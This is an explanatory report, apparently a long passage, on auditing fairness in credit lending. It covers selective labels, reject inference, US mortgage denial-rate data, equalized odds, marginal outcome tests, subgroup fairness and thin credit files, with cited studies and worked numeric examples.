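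Coston and colleagues tested the approach on 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which ended in a loan. They simulated the funding decisions and defaults so they knew every applicant's outcome. Evaluating models on funded applicants alone understated the difference in predicted risk between disadvantaged regions and the rest. By filling in outcomes for applicants who weren't funded, they could build models with smaller differences and similar accuracy. The simulation satisfied the first assumption by design, so it shows only how well the method works when that assumption is true.

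Errors in the filled-in outcomes can create or hide a gap. If a model predicts that 60% of refused applicants in both groups of the main example would have repaid, the lender counts 96 of A's refused applicants and 168 of B's as creditworthy. The estimated TPRs are then 89.4% and 78.9%, although the true rate is 90% in each group. Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula in which this distortion grows with the group's denial rate and with the model's error about the people refused, so the same error distorts the estimate more for the group that the lender refuses more often.

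Reject inference has produced modest results on the credit industry's own problem of building better scorecards. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found it difficult and of limited benefit for training a model. Correcting a model's *evaluation* for the missing applicants was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to choose an acceptance rate raised profit by about 8%. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The German bank refused the people it considered most likely to default, and its data do not reveal the quantity that reject inference is meant to correct. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that repeated retraining with such methods can raise accuracy while recall (the share of actual positives a model detects) collapses.

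A model's predictions about refused applicants do not prove that the refusals were right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones. The model rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the paper takes as evidence that the rejections rested on genuine credit risk. The result shows that the model's ratings largely matched the underwriters' decisions. No one knows whether the 256 would have defaulted, because none of them got the loan.

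### How different could refused applicants be?

An auditor can set a limit on how much refused applicants differ from similar borrowers, rather than assume they behave alike, and check which conclusions still hold. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, applied this approach to 372,346 applications to the same Australian bank, about a third of which led to a loan. They assumed that applicants without a loan could be riskier than funded applicants with the same recorded details, by up to a chosen multiple.

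A score's accuracy here is how often it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, where 50% is no better than chance. If unfunded applicants were no riskier than similar borrowers, the accuracy was 63.7%. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, it could be anywhere from 57.5% to 70.5%. Even a multiple of 1.25 made differences between income groups impossible to judge, because the range was 58.1% to 65.4% for applicants below the median income and 56.7% to 65.3% for those above it.

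Another comparison, which held up better, found that the score's average squared error was 24% larger for funded applicants with below-median incomes. This disparity could disappear among all applicants only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded applicants. The bank's staff might be able to judge whether that is plausible. The choice of multiple also affects who gets a loan. If the bank lent to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, allowing for a multiple of 2 when building the score would change the decision on 10.1% of applications.

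Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, set no limit on how much refused applicants may differ from approved ones. They ask whether a lender could replace its rule with one that makes fewer mistakes about both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. They fill in every missing outcome in the existing rule's favor, treating it as right about everyone with no repayment record. If a rival rule still makes fewer mistakes about both groups, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

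This result is possible partly because Liu and colleagues measure fairness by approval rates, which are fully observable in the data. The method also needs some repayments and some defaults among every kind of applicant, which a lender with a firm minimum score cannot supply. Liu and colleagues rely on assumptions like those of reject inference to determine the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness exactly. The work is still theoretical, with software and applications in development.

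### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a bank assigns applications to loan officers at random. Officers who approve 70% of applicants see 5% of their borrowers default, those who approve 80% see 7%, and those who approve 90% see 9%. If this trend continued, an officer who approved everyone would see 11% default, so about 89% of all applicants are creditworthy. An officer who approves 80% lends to 74.4 future repayers per 100 applicants, which makes the true positive rate 74.4 / 89, or about 84%. Repeating the calculation for each group shows whether the rates differ.

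David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull developed this approach for bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers can see whether a defendant misses court or is arrested again only if the judge releases that defendant. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021), they estimated that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct.

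They then examined an algorithm in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), which covers 595,186 cases and 268 judges, whom the courts assigned almost at random. When set to release 73% of defendants, the city's average, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Most of that gap came from defendants who would miss court or be arrested if released. Among those who would not, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so a test of equal opportunity alone might have missed the disparity.

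An estimate that used only released defendants was just 1.2 points lower, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that selective labels caused little bias in this setting. Their result suggests that the problem is not always severe, but it may not carry over to credit, because New York judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, whereas the Australian bank funded about a third of applications. The same researchers later corrected bail algorithms for the missing outcomes in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), which removed the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

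The method requires decision-makers who differ in leniency and applicants assigned to them almost at random. A lender that runs every application through one model with one cutoff has neither. Even where loan officers decide, the comparison is unreliable if the lenient ones also offer cheaper loans, because the lower cost might itself reduce defaults.

### Lending to some people at random

The most direct way to find out is to lend to some of the people who would normally be refused. If the lender in the main example approved a random tenth of the people it now refuses, it would make 16 extra loans in A and 28 in B. On average, 9 of the new borrowers in A and 7 in B would repay. The plausible range for A's TPR would shrink from 83.5–100% to roughly 86–94%, and B's from 69–100% to roughly 85–96%. The ranges would still overlap, and 28 of the 44 new borrowers would default. A larger lender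 could get a precise estimate by approving the same fraction of the people it refuses, but it would also put more people into debts they could not repay.

One lender has done something similar. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes data from Kreditech, a German company that gave 1,967 customers small loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those who had passed the usual screening. The company normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the same share of the unscored customers would have passed, the rest defaulted about 3.2 times as often as accepted customers. Most of them may still have repaid. If a tenth of accepted customers defaulted, for instance, about two-thirds of the people whom the scorecard would have refused repaid.

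A lender can limit random approval to some applicants. In their simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues rewarded the lender for approving more of the applicants it knew least about. The true equal-opportunity gap fell to 3 points, but the lender gained about 61% less on top of its starting funds than under the profit-only method. When the lender instead always refused the least promising applicants and decided at random on the rest, the gap was 5 points and its gains were about 48% smaller than under the profit-only method.

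### Repayment depends on the loan

Whether someone would repay depends on the loan as well as the person, but all these methods treat it as a fixed fact about the person. Someone who can spare $350 a month might want to borrow $10,000 over three years. They could afford the monthly payment of about $313 at 8% interest, but not the payment of about $398 at 25%.

If a lender charges group B more and some borrowers in the group default because of the price, the records list them as people who would default. Equal opportunity compares false denial rates only among creditworthy applicants, so it leaves these borrowers out, and refusing similar people in future counts as correct. The lender can then report equal false denial rates even though its own pricing reduced the number of people who count as creditworthy. Researchers sometimes use loans from competitors to see how refused applicants behave,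 but these loans have the same weakness, since they show whether applicants repaid a different loan on different terms.

Earlier exclusion can also affect the label. Someone lenders have refused for years may have less savings and no record of repayment, and so may really be more likely to default. Equal opportunity takes that person's present ability to repay as given. In the simulated market of Valdrighi and colleagues, a borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default but does not change after a refusal, so a refused applicant cannot improve it.

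Valdrighi and colleagues allow that the missing label may be a hidden fact about each refused applicant, or may be undefined until someone makes the loan. On the second view, the false denial rate has no definite value until the auditor specifies the loan, its price and the period. The Australian studies, for example, counted only defaults within five months.

### What a denial rate needs

A denial rate avoids these difficulties because it depends only on applications and decisions. In the main example the rates are exactly 16% and 28%, regardless of whether the refused applicants would have repaid or what terms they would have faced. A lender can compute these rates as soon as it has made its decisions, without waiting months or years to see whether loans are repaid.

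Audits of denial rates also need less data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compared audits in which an outsider submits cases to a model one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. A test of demographic parity could use every case in the pool, while a test of equal opportunity could use only cases already known to be positive and needed significantly more data to reach a conclusion. To test equal opportunity in lending, someone would first have to assemble a pool of applicants whose creditworthiness is known, including people whom lenders normally refuse.

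A denial rate is simple, but it contains no information about mistakes. B's denial rate would be 28% whether all 280 people refused were creditworthy or none were.

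## What do US mortgage records show when the measures are compared?

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most US mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive, their decisions, and each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. The public files leave out credit scores and repayment. A group at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia linked a confidential version, which includes scores for recent years, to loan payment records and estimated both denial rates and a kind of error rate for the same market. Lenders refused Black applicants more often than white applicants throughout the study period. By 2019, the two groups' approval rates were almost equal among people who later defaulted, but a gap remained among people who kept up their payments.

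### Denial rates in 2024

Published denial rates cover different loans. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026), the working paper on which *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* is based, covers first mortgages for buying a home to live in. *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, also covers owner-occupied homes, but it includes loans for rehabilitation and home improvement as well as purchase.

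| Denial rate, 2024 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home purchase only | 12.1% | 27.2% | 21.0% | 10.1% |
| All purposes | 14.0% | 27.4% | 20.1% | not listed |

The Black–white gap in denial rates is 15.1 percentage points for home purchase loans and 13.4 points for loans of all purposes. The adverse impact ratio, which is the Black approval rate divided by the white approval rate, is 0.83 for home purchase loans and 0.84 for all purposes. Since 2018, the gap for home purchase loans has ranged from 12.8 points in 2019 to 15.6 points in 2020, with no clear trend.

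In 2004, the first year of the all-purpose series, lenders refused 36.5% of Black applicants and 20.1% of white applicants. By 2024 the gap had shrunk by 3 points, and the adverse impact ratio, which compares approval rates, had risen from 0.79 to 0.84. Denial rates had fallen for both groups, but proportionally more for white applicants, so Black applicants went from 1.8 times as likely to be refused to almost twice as likely. An auditor who compared approval rates would therefore report progress, even though the ratio of denial rates had worsened.

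FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators that publishes the records, has released the 2025 data from 4,782 institutions, but its announcement does not include denial rates by group. *Mortgage Denial Rates Largely Decline in 2025* (Clark, 2026) reports that denial rates fell for most kinds of mortgage that year but rose slightly for purchase loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and for those backed by the Department of Agriculture. Because 36% of Black home-purchase applicants sought FHA loans in 2024, compared with 15% of white applicants, a lower overall denial rate in 2025 need not mean a smaller gap between the two groups.

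### Six measures of one market

In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) started with 415.3 million applications filed between 2004 and 2023. They kept the 211.8 million that were for first mortgages, came from Asian, Black, Hispanic or white applicants, and were approved or denied. To learn who repaid, they matched approved loans to the records of large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments, using details such as the date, amount and ZIP code. After some cleaning, this left 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021.

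In their study, a loan counts as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. 8.3% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic borrowers, 2.3% of white borrowers and 1.8% of Asian borrowers. These rates cover only people who got a loan, so they don't measure each group's overall repayment rate.

The study applies six measures. Equalized odds takes up two rows below because it has two halves.

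| Measure | What it compares | Black applicants or borrowers relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Denial rates among all applicants | Higher, in every state |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among all borrowers | Higher by 2 to 13 points, depending on the year |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borrowers who barely qualified | Higher |
| Equalized odds, people who repaid | Share with every application approved | Lower by about 6 points |
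| Equalized odds, people who defaulted | Share with every application approved | About equal from 2019 |
| Conditional demographic parity | Denial rates among applicants with similar recorded traits | Higher, by an amount that depends on the traits |
| Representativeness | Share of approved applicants against share of low-risk applicants | Slightly over-represented |

The gap in denial rates was fairly stable until 2016 and then narrowed. The gap in default rates widened sharply during the 2007–2008 financial crisis and again during the 2020 pandemic.

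To measure representativeness, Elzayn and colleagues compare the applicants whom lenders approved with the same number of applicants with the lowest predicted risk of default. The Black share of the lowest-risk group was slightly smaller than the Black share of those approved. The risk predictions come from a model trained on past borrowers, so they are subject to the selective labels problem.

Anyone can look up these measures by state, year, race and sex on the Philadelphia Fed's interactive website, *Mortgage Fairness Explorer*. It covers only approvals and denials, not what borrowers pay.

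### Error rates from people who applied twice

Elzayn and colleagues estimated false denials by looking at people who sought the same mortgage from more than one lender. If one lender refused an applicant and another approved the loan, the researchers could check the refusal against whether the applicant repaid.

HMDA files contain no names or personal identifiers, so Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and Shin (2025), in *Precision Without Labels*, inferred which applications came from the same person. They sorted 65.5 million applications filed between 2018 and 2023 into groups that matched exactly on nine traits, including census tract, loan type, and the applicant's race, sex and age. Within each group, an algorithm paired applications that were also close in date, income, loan amount, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

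They then needed to know how many pairs were mistakes, with no list of true pairs to check against. Their solution uses the fact that a buyer can take out only one first mortgage on a property. A pair in which both applications led to a loan must therefore combine two different people. Suppose 80% of applications lead to a loan. Among pairs of strangers, about 64% would then show two loans (0.8 × 0.8). If only 5% of the algorithm's pairs do, at most 5/64 of them, or about 8%, can be mistaken. In general,

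Share of false pairs ≤ (share of pairs with two loans) / p²

where p is the chance that an application leads to a loan. Their preferred settings produced 314,344 pairs, of which they estimate that 92.3% really came from one person.

With these pairs, Elzayn and colleagues calculated how often applicants had all their applications approved, for loans made from 2018 to 2021. Among people who later defaulted, the rate was around 15% for both Black and white applicants, though it was slightly lower for Black applicants in 2018 before becoming approximately equal from 2019. Among people who did not default, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have every application approved. That gap also shrank over the four years but did not close.

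Equalized odds therefore did not hold in this market. Error rates among defaulters were roughly equal across groups, but equal opportunity was not met, and overall denial rates remained far apart. The study is evidence that one error rate can come close to parity while access stays unequal. That is a weaker finding than a denial gap in a real market that fully meets equalized odds.

The same figures imply that lenders distinguished repayers from defaulters less well among Black applicants. White repayers were more likely than white defaulters to have every application approved, and the corresponding gap among Black applicants was nearly 6 percentage points smaller. Elzayn and colleagues found it remarkable that Black repayers' success rate was much closer to that of white defaulters than to that of white repayers.

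### What the repeat applicants leave out

This sample includes only people who got a loan, so it omits creditworthy people whom every lender refused. The invented figures below show how much this omission could matter. In each group, 1,000 creditworthy people apply to two lenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | 810 | 648 |
| One approval and one refusal | 180 | 144 |
| Two refusals | 10 | 208 |
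| Share with two approvals, among people approved at least once | 82% | 82% |
| False denial rate over all applications | 10% | 28% |

The method would find perfect parity between these groups because it leaves out the people who could not borrow at all, 10 in A and 208 in B. It could also err in the opposite direction if fewer creditworthy Black applicants than white applicants were refused everywhere. The data don't show which is the case.

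About 22% of mortgage applicants apply more than once, but the 314,344 pairs contain only about 1% of the applications studied, because the algorithm accepts only near-identical ones. *Precision Without Labels* acknowledges that the pairs may not be representative. People who have been approved also have less reason to apply again, which may be why about 85% of the defaulters in the sample had been refused at least once, far more than ordinary denial rates would suggest.

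People whose first application failed tended to report a higher income on the second and ask for a slightly smaller loan, so some of the "wrong" refusals may have been reasonable responses to a weaker application.

### Why average default rates can mislead

Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers, but this does not show that lenders hold them to a lower standard. A default rate covers all borrowers, including many who were never close to refusal, so Black borrowers could default more often even if lenders demanded more of Black applicants. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

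A hypothetical lender can predict each applicant's chance of default exactly. It approves everyone whose chance is 10% or less, regardless of group. Each group has 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 2% chance of default (approved) | 700 | 300 |
| Applicants with a 10% chance of default (approved) | 200 | 400 |
| Applicants with a 30% chance of default (refused) | 100 | 300 |
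| Denial rate | 10% | 30% |
| Default rate among all borrowers | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| **Default rate among the riskiest borrowers approved** | **10%** | **10%** |
| False denial rate | 7% | 24% |
| False approval rate | 53% | 34% |

The average default rate is higher in B only because more of B's borrowers are near the cutoff. At the cutoff, borrowers in the two groups default equally often, which indicates a single standard. The marginal outcome test checks for this by comparing only the people who barely got a loan. It goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the 1950s.

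The single standard also violates both conditions of equalized odds, as the bottom two rows show. The lender refuses creditworthy people in B more than three times as often as those in A, because a larger share of them look risky on paper. A gap in false denial rates therefore doesn't prove that a lender holds one group to a stricter standard.

Applicants who barely qualified are hard to identify. Elzayn and colleagues considered using applicants with middling credit scores, but at every score Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, so a score did not indicate the same risk for both groups. Instead, they used the repeat applicants again and treated anyone with one approval and one refusal as marginal, because lenders had disagreed about that person.

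Marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than marginal white borrowers. For Black borrowers, this was true in 28 of the 29 states with enough data to plot. Taken at face value, this means lenders applied a slightly lower standard to Black applicants, whereas the denial gap seems to suggest a higher one.

Elzayn and colleagues offer several explanations. Public programs and industry efforts to approve more minority borrowers could produce the pattern, and so could an error in lenders' models. The researchers trained a model to predict default without using race, and it underestimated the risk of Black applicants. A lender using a similar model would unintentionally approve riskier Black applicants at the margin. Finally, lenders may care about a loan's profit as well as its risk.

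According to the Philadelphia Fed, for the test to work as a comparison of standards, the lenders that mainly serve one group must also be no more lenient than those that mainly serve another. That is doubtful, because Black and white applicants tend to use different lenders. When García and Garriga compared applicants at the same lender, the Black–white gap in denials fell by almost half. Lenders that refuse many people might have stricter rules or riskier applicants, and denial rates alone don't show which.

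The marginal test and the error rates conflict less than they seem to. In the invented example, a lender applying the single standard approves a far smaller share of B's future defaulters than of A's. If the lender relaxes its standard for B or underestimates B's risk, it approves more of B's future defaulters. The gap in false approval rates then narrows, and marginal borrowers in B default more often than those in A. Elzayn and colleagues found both patterns. They conclude that the records are inconsistent with a lender who decides purely on correctly estimated default risk, because such a lender would pass the marginal test and would generally not approve defaulters at equal rates.

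### How the choice of controls changes the gap

A test of conditional demographic parity needs no repayment data, but someone has to decide which traits the compared applicants should share. Elzayn and colleagues tried several lists of traits. The shortest included the loan's purpose and amount, the applicant's income, and whether there was a co-applicant. Longer lists added the credit score, the length of the loan, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. The longest lists also included the recommendation of the automated underwriting software that most large lenders use, and one of them included the county.

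The statistical model varied too, from a linear one to a machine-learning one that let the traits interact freely. In every version, lenders refused Black applicants more often than similar white applicants, but the largest gap was more than six times the smallest. The gap tended to shrink as the list of traits grew and as the model became more flexible.

García and Garriga's figures for 2024 home purchases show the effect one step at a time:

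| What the compared applicants have in common | Black–white gap in denial rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 points |
| Income and loan amount | 12.3 points |
| Income, loan amount and loan type | 13.9 points |
| Income, loan amount, loan type and debt-to-income ratio | 11.1 points |
| Income, loan amount, loan type and lender | 7.8 points |

The first figure is slightly below the 15.1 points reported earlier because the sample excludes incomplete records. The last is the study's headline estimate. According to the study's text, the 7.8-point figure also compares people with the same debt-to-income ratio, but the results table lists that control only for the 11.1-point figure. In a separate calculation, income, loan amount, loan type and debt-to-income ratio together account for at most 41% of the 14.6-point gap. For Hispanic applicants, these traits account for only 6% of an 8.5-point gap.

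None of these estimates accounts for credit scores. García and Garriga calculate that missing factors would need to matter only about a third as much as the recorded ones to eliminate the 7.8-point gap, and they consider this plausible given how well credit scores predict default. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022) used the confidential files for 2018 to 2020, which include credit scores, and estimated a gap of 2.9 points. It covered only conventional 30-year purchase loans, which excludes FHA borrowers, so credit scores may not explain the whole difference between the two estimates. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) also used confidential data and found that recorded risk factors explain most of the disparity in denials.

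The estimate with the most controls is not necessarily the most accurate. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants in one district and 10% in another, whatever their race, and that 80% of Black applicants but only 20% of white applicants live in the first. The lender then refuses 26% of Black applicants and 14% of white applicants, a gap of 12 points. Among applicants from the same district, the gap is zero. If the lender has a sound reason to treat the districts differently, zero better describes how it treats similar people. If it does not, controlling for district hides the disparity the auditor was looking for. Elzayn and colleagues make this point about their own county control, since refusing a loan because of the neighborhood is generally illegal.

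With too few controls, a gap may reflect differences in risk that the lender was right to consider. Controlling for the lender compares applicants within each institution, which suits an investigation of one bank. But when Black applicants are concentrated at lenders that refuse more people, that concentration is part of why they are refused more often, and the 7.8-point estimate leaves it out.

The software's recommendation is an especially useful control because it comes before the lender's final decision. Among applicants whom the software recommended for approval, lenders refused 14.0% of Black applicants and 5.3% of white applicants. Among those with similar finances at the same lender, the difference was still 6.6 percentage points. García and Garriga think this suggests that human judgment adds to the disparity, though they allow that credit history or problems with documents could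 explain it. Bhutta and colleagues point to a disparity at the earlier stage, where the software recommends approval less often for minority applicants even though it does not consider race.

There is some evidence that lenders' own choices contribute to racial gaps in access to loans. Hurtado and Sakong, in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants even at the same bank and with the same loan officer, although minority and white borrowers paid nearly the same. Maury, Suher and Zhang (2026), in *Enforcing Fair Lending*, studied legal actions from 1991 to 2023. After settling claims of discrimination against Black borrowers, lenders significantly reduced their denial rates for Black applicants, enough to offset their earlier disparity relative to competitors. This suggests that applicants'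 finances did not fully explain the earlier gap.

### Do the measures agree about states?

Elzayn and colleagues also compared the measures across 40 states, using data from 2018 to 2021. States with a large gap in denial rates tended to have a large gap in false denials, but the correlation was only 0.47, so one explains about a fifth of the variation in the other. The marginal outcome test was negatively correlated with the denial gap (−0.41). In states where lenders denied Black applicants at especially high rates compared with white applicants, marginal Black borrowers also tended to default more often than marginal white borrowers.

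Regulators who ranked states by different measures would therefore send investigators to different places. No state was among the ten best or the ten worst on all six measures. Some of the figures are imprecise because the researchers included states with as few as five Black applicants in the relevant sample. A few comparisons hold on all six measures. California had smaller violations than Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma, and Missouri had larger violations than ten other states.

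## Which subgroups can disappear inside a group average?

Comparing women with men, or Black with white applicants, averages over everyone in each group. A lender can have equal error rates for women and men, and for urban and rural applicants, while refusing more than a third of creditworthy rural women.

Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people apply from each of four subgroups. The table shows the share of them whom the lender approves.

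| | Urban | Rural | Both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 65% | **80%** |
| Men | 65% | 95% | **80%** |
| **Both sexes** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |

The lender passes equal opportunity tests by sex and by place. Yet its false denial rate is 35% for rural women and urban men and 5% for everyone else. Equalized odds offers no extra protection, because false approval rates can average out in the same way.

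The cancellation is exact only because the four subgroups are the same size. If just 200 creditworthy people applied from each rural subgroup, the lender would approve 90% of creditworthy women and 70% of creditworthy men. An auditor would conclude that the lender favors women, which is true on average but not for rural women. If the lender responded by lowering its cutoff for all men, it would approve more rural men, who already do well, but no more rural women.

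### Fairness gerrymandering

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a result. In their example, a classifier accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity on both, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. A model trained in the ordinary way can produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

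Their remedy is to require near-parity for every subgroup in a large, defined collection, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. An audit then becomes a search for the subgroup with the worst violation. Applied to false denials, the condition for each subgroup is

(creditworthy members of the subgroup ÷ all applicants) × |subgroup's false denial rate − overall false denial rate| ≤ γ

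where γ is the tolerance the auditor chooses. If 5,000 people apply in the four-subgroup example and 4,000 are creditworthy, each subgroup supplies a fifth of all applicants and differs from the overall rate by 15 percentage points. The result is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, so the lender fails at a tolerance of 0.02.

An auditor can check every combination of two protected attributes. When there are many attributes, the auditor can instead train a second model to predict the lender's decisions about creditworthy applicants from those attributes alone. If the model predicts better than chance, the applicants whose refusal it predicts form a subgroup that the lender treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient method can be expected to find the worst subgroup in every case, so auditors have to rely on standard learning methods that sometimes miss it.

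Even in the small example, a linear regression that includes sex and place but not their combination would miss the disparity, because neither attribute predicts approval by itself. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for subgroups in their experiments. They acknowledge that their search may overlook a larger disparity than the one it finds.

Weighting each gap by subgroup size can hide large gaps in small subgroups. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants overall but refuses every creditworthy member of one subgroup, and those members make up 1% of all applicants. The gap is 80 percentage points, but the weighted violation is only 0.008, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Among a million applicants, the lender would refuse all 10,000 creditworthy people in that subgroup. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can estimate rates reliably for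 very small subgroups.

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether such gaps arise in real data. They used four datasets, on violent crime in US communities, bar exams, school performance and income. On three of them, models trained for parity on single attributes had much larger subgroup gaps than models trained for subgroup parity. On the bar exam data, training for parity on single attributes was almost enough to produce subgroup parity too.

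In the crime data, enforcing subgroup parity cut the worst weighted violation from 0.026 to under 0.005 but raised the model's error rate from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a weight of 10%, that cut would shrink the gap from 26 percentage points to less than 5. None of the datasets concerned lending, and each had at most 2,053 records. Kearns and colleagues also measured their results on the same records they used to train the models, so the gains might be smaller for new people.

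### Accurate scores for every subgroup

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed "multicalibration", which sets requirements for the score instead of the error rates. It extends calibration, the match between scores and actual repayment rates, to every sufficiently large subgroup that a chosen type of calculation can identify from the data. This prevents a lender from giving everyone in a poor district the district's average score when the lender's data could identify those more likely to repay. It does not guarantee equal approval. If a score correctly gives everyone in one subgroup an 80% chance of repaying and everyone in another a 60% chance, a lender with a cutoff of 70% approves everyone in the first subgroup and nobody in the second. Creditworthy people in the second subgroup then have a false denial rate of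 100%, although the score is accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend such differences using the example of a forecaster who predicts rain for two cities a year ahead. If the forecaster correctly gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and the other 20%, sunny days in the first city had a higher forecast chance of rain, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

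Loan data also show matching calibration alongside unequal error rates. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* examined 1,344,936 completed Lending Club loans with a model that predicts default. The model's calibration curves were nearly identical for borrowers with low, middle and high incomes. Its recall, the share of defaulters it flags, was 72.8% for defaulters earning under $50,000, 66.7% for middle-income defaulters and 56.0% for those earning over $100,000. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would therefore approve 27% of the low-income defaulters and 44% of the high-income ones.

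To find the causes of this 16.9-point gap, the study removed information from the model in two steps:

| Information available to the model | Gap in recall, low versus high income | Reduction as a share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 16.9 points | |
| Everything except income | 7.5 points | 56% |
| Everything except income and interest rate | 3.6 points | 23% |

Interest rates mattered because Lending Club had already set them using its own estimate of risk. High-income defaulters had paid a median rate of 14.5%, against 15.3% for low-income defaulters, and the model scored loans with lower rates as safer. The study links the remaining 21% of the gap mainly to loan size and home ownership, which are partly proxies for income. The remaining gap was 2.6 points on loans held back for testing.

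These shares depend on the order of the steps. Income and interest rate overlap, so the interest rate could have accounted for a larger share if it had been removed first. The gap is also not proof of unfairness, since a single cutoff can produce unequal error rates when groups differ in risk. The data cover only people who got a loan.

The same study has a small example of an average hiding a subgroup. Without income or interest rate as inputs, the model had slightly higher recall for middle-income defaulters than for low-income ones (63.7% against 62.8%). Among smaller loans of similar size, recall was higher for low-income defaulters. The overall order was different because middle-income defaulters had borrowed more, a median of $16,000 against $10,000, and the model rated larger loans as riskier for everyone.

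### Thin credit files

Some applicants are hard to score because their credit records contain little information. Suppose half the applicants in each of two subgroups have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 65% chance, so the repayment base rate is 80% in both. The lender approves only applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 85%. In the subgroup with long credit histories, it can tell the two halves apart and approves the applicants with a 95% chance. In the subgroup with thin files, it lacks the information to separate them, so it scores everyone at 80% and rejects them all.

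| | Long histories | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment base rate | 80% | 80% |
| Scores given | 95% or 65% | 80% |
| Denial rate | 50% | 100% |
| False denial rate | 41% | 100% |

The score is calibrated in both subgroups, and the difference in denial rates comes entirely from missing information. With a cutoff of 75%, the missing information would help applicants with thin files, because the lender would approve all of them. Thin files therefore do the most harm to people whose group average is below the cutoff.

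Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this problem in the US mortgage market, using TransUnion records from 2009 to 2017. To include people whose mortgage applications had failed, they checked whether those people later fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked defaulters as riskier than repayers 7% less accurately for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurately for the lowest-income quarter than for everyone else.

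About half of the accuracy gap (46% for minority applicants) came from the contents of the credit files. Minority and low-income applicants more often had short or thin records, past defaults, or only one kind of loan, and scores are less accurate for anyone with such a file. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, where 0.5 is chance. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

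The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson tentatively attribute it to less predictable lives, since minority and low-income workers' earnings tend to be more exposed to recessions. Adding data on payday loans did not help. Almost none of the gap came from the scoring model itself, since it barely changed when they trained separate models for each group or gave the groups equal weight in training.

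They then used an economic model of mortgage lending to estimate the effect of better information. If scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from fewer mistaken refusals. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders would also refuse some applicants they now approve by mistake. These estimates assume perfect competition among lenders and ignore loan prices.

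Blattner and Nelson grouped all racial and ethnic minorities together, so their averages may hide differences between, for example, Black and Asian applicants. They also warn that thin credit files can perpetuate themselves, because a person who cannot borrow cannot build a repayment record.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far a better model could improve predictions from existing credit files. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model and found that the model predicted default more accurately for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. Both results can hold, because a new model can improve predictions for people with poor data and still predict better for people with good data.

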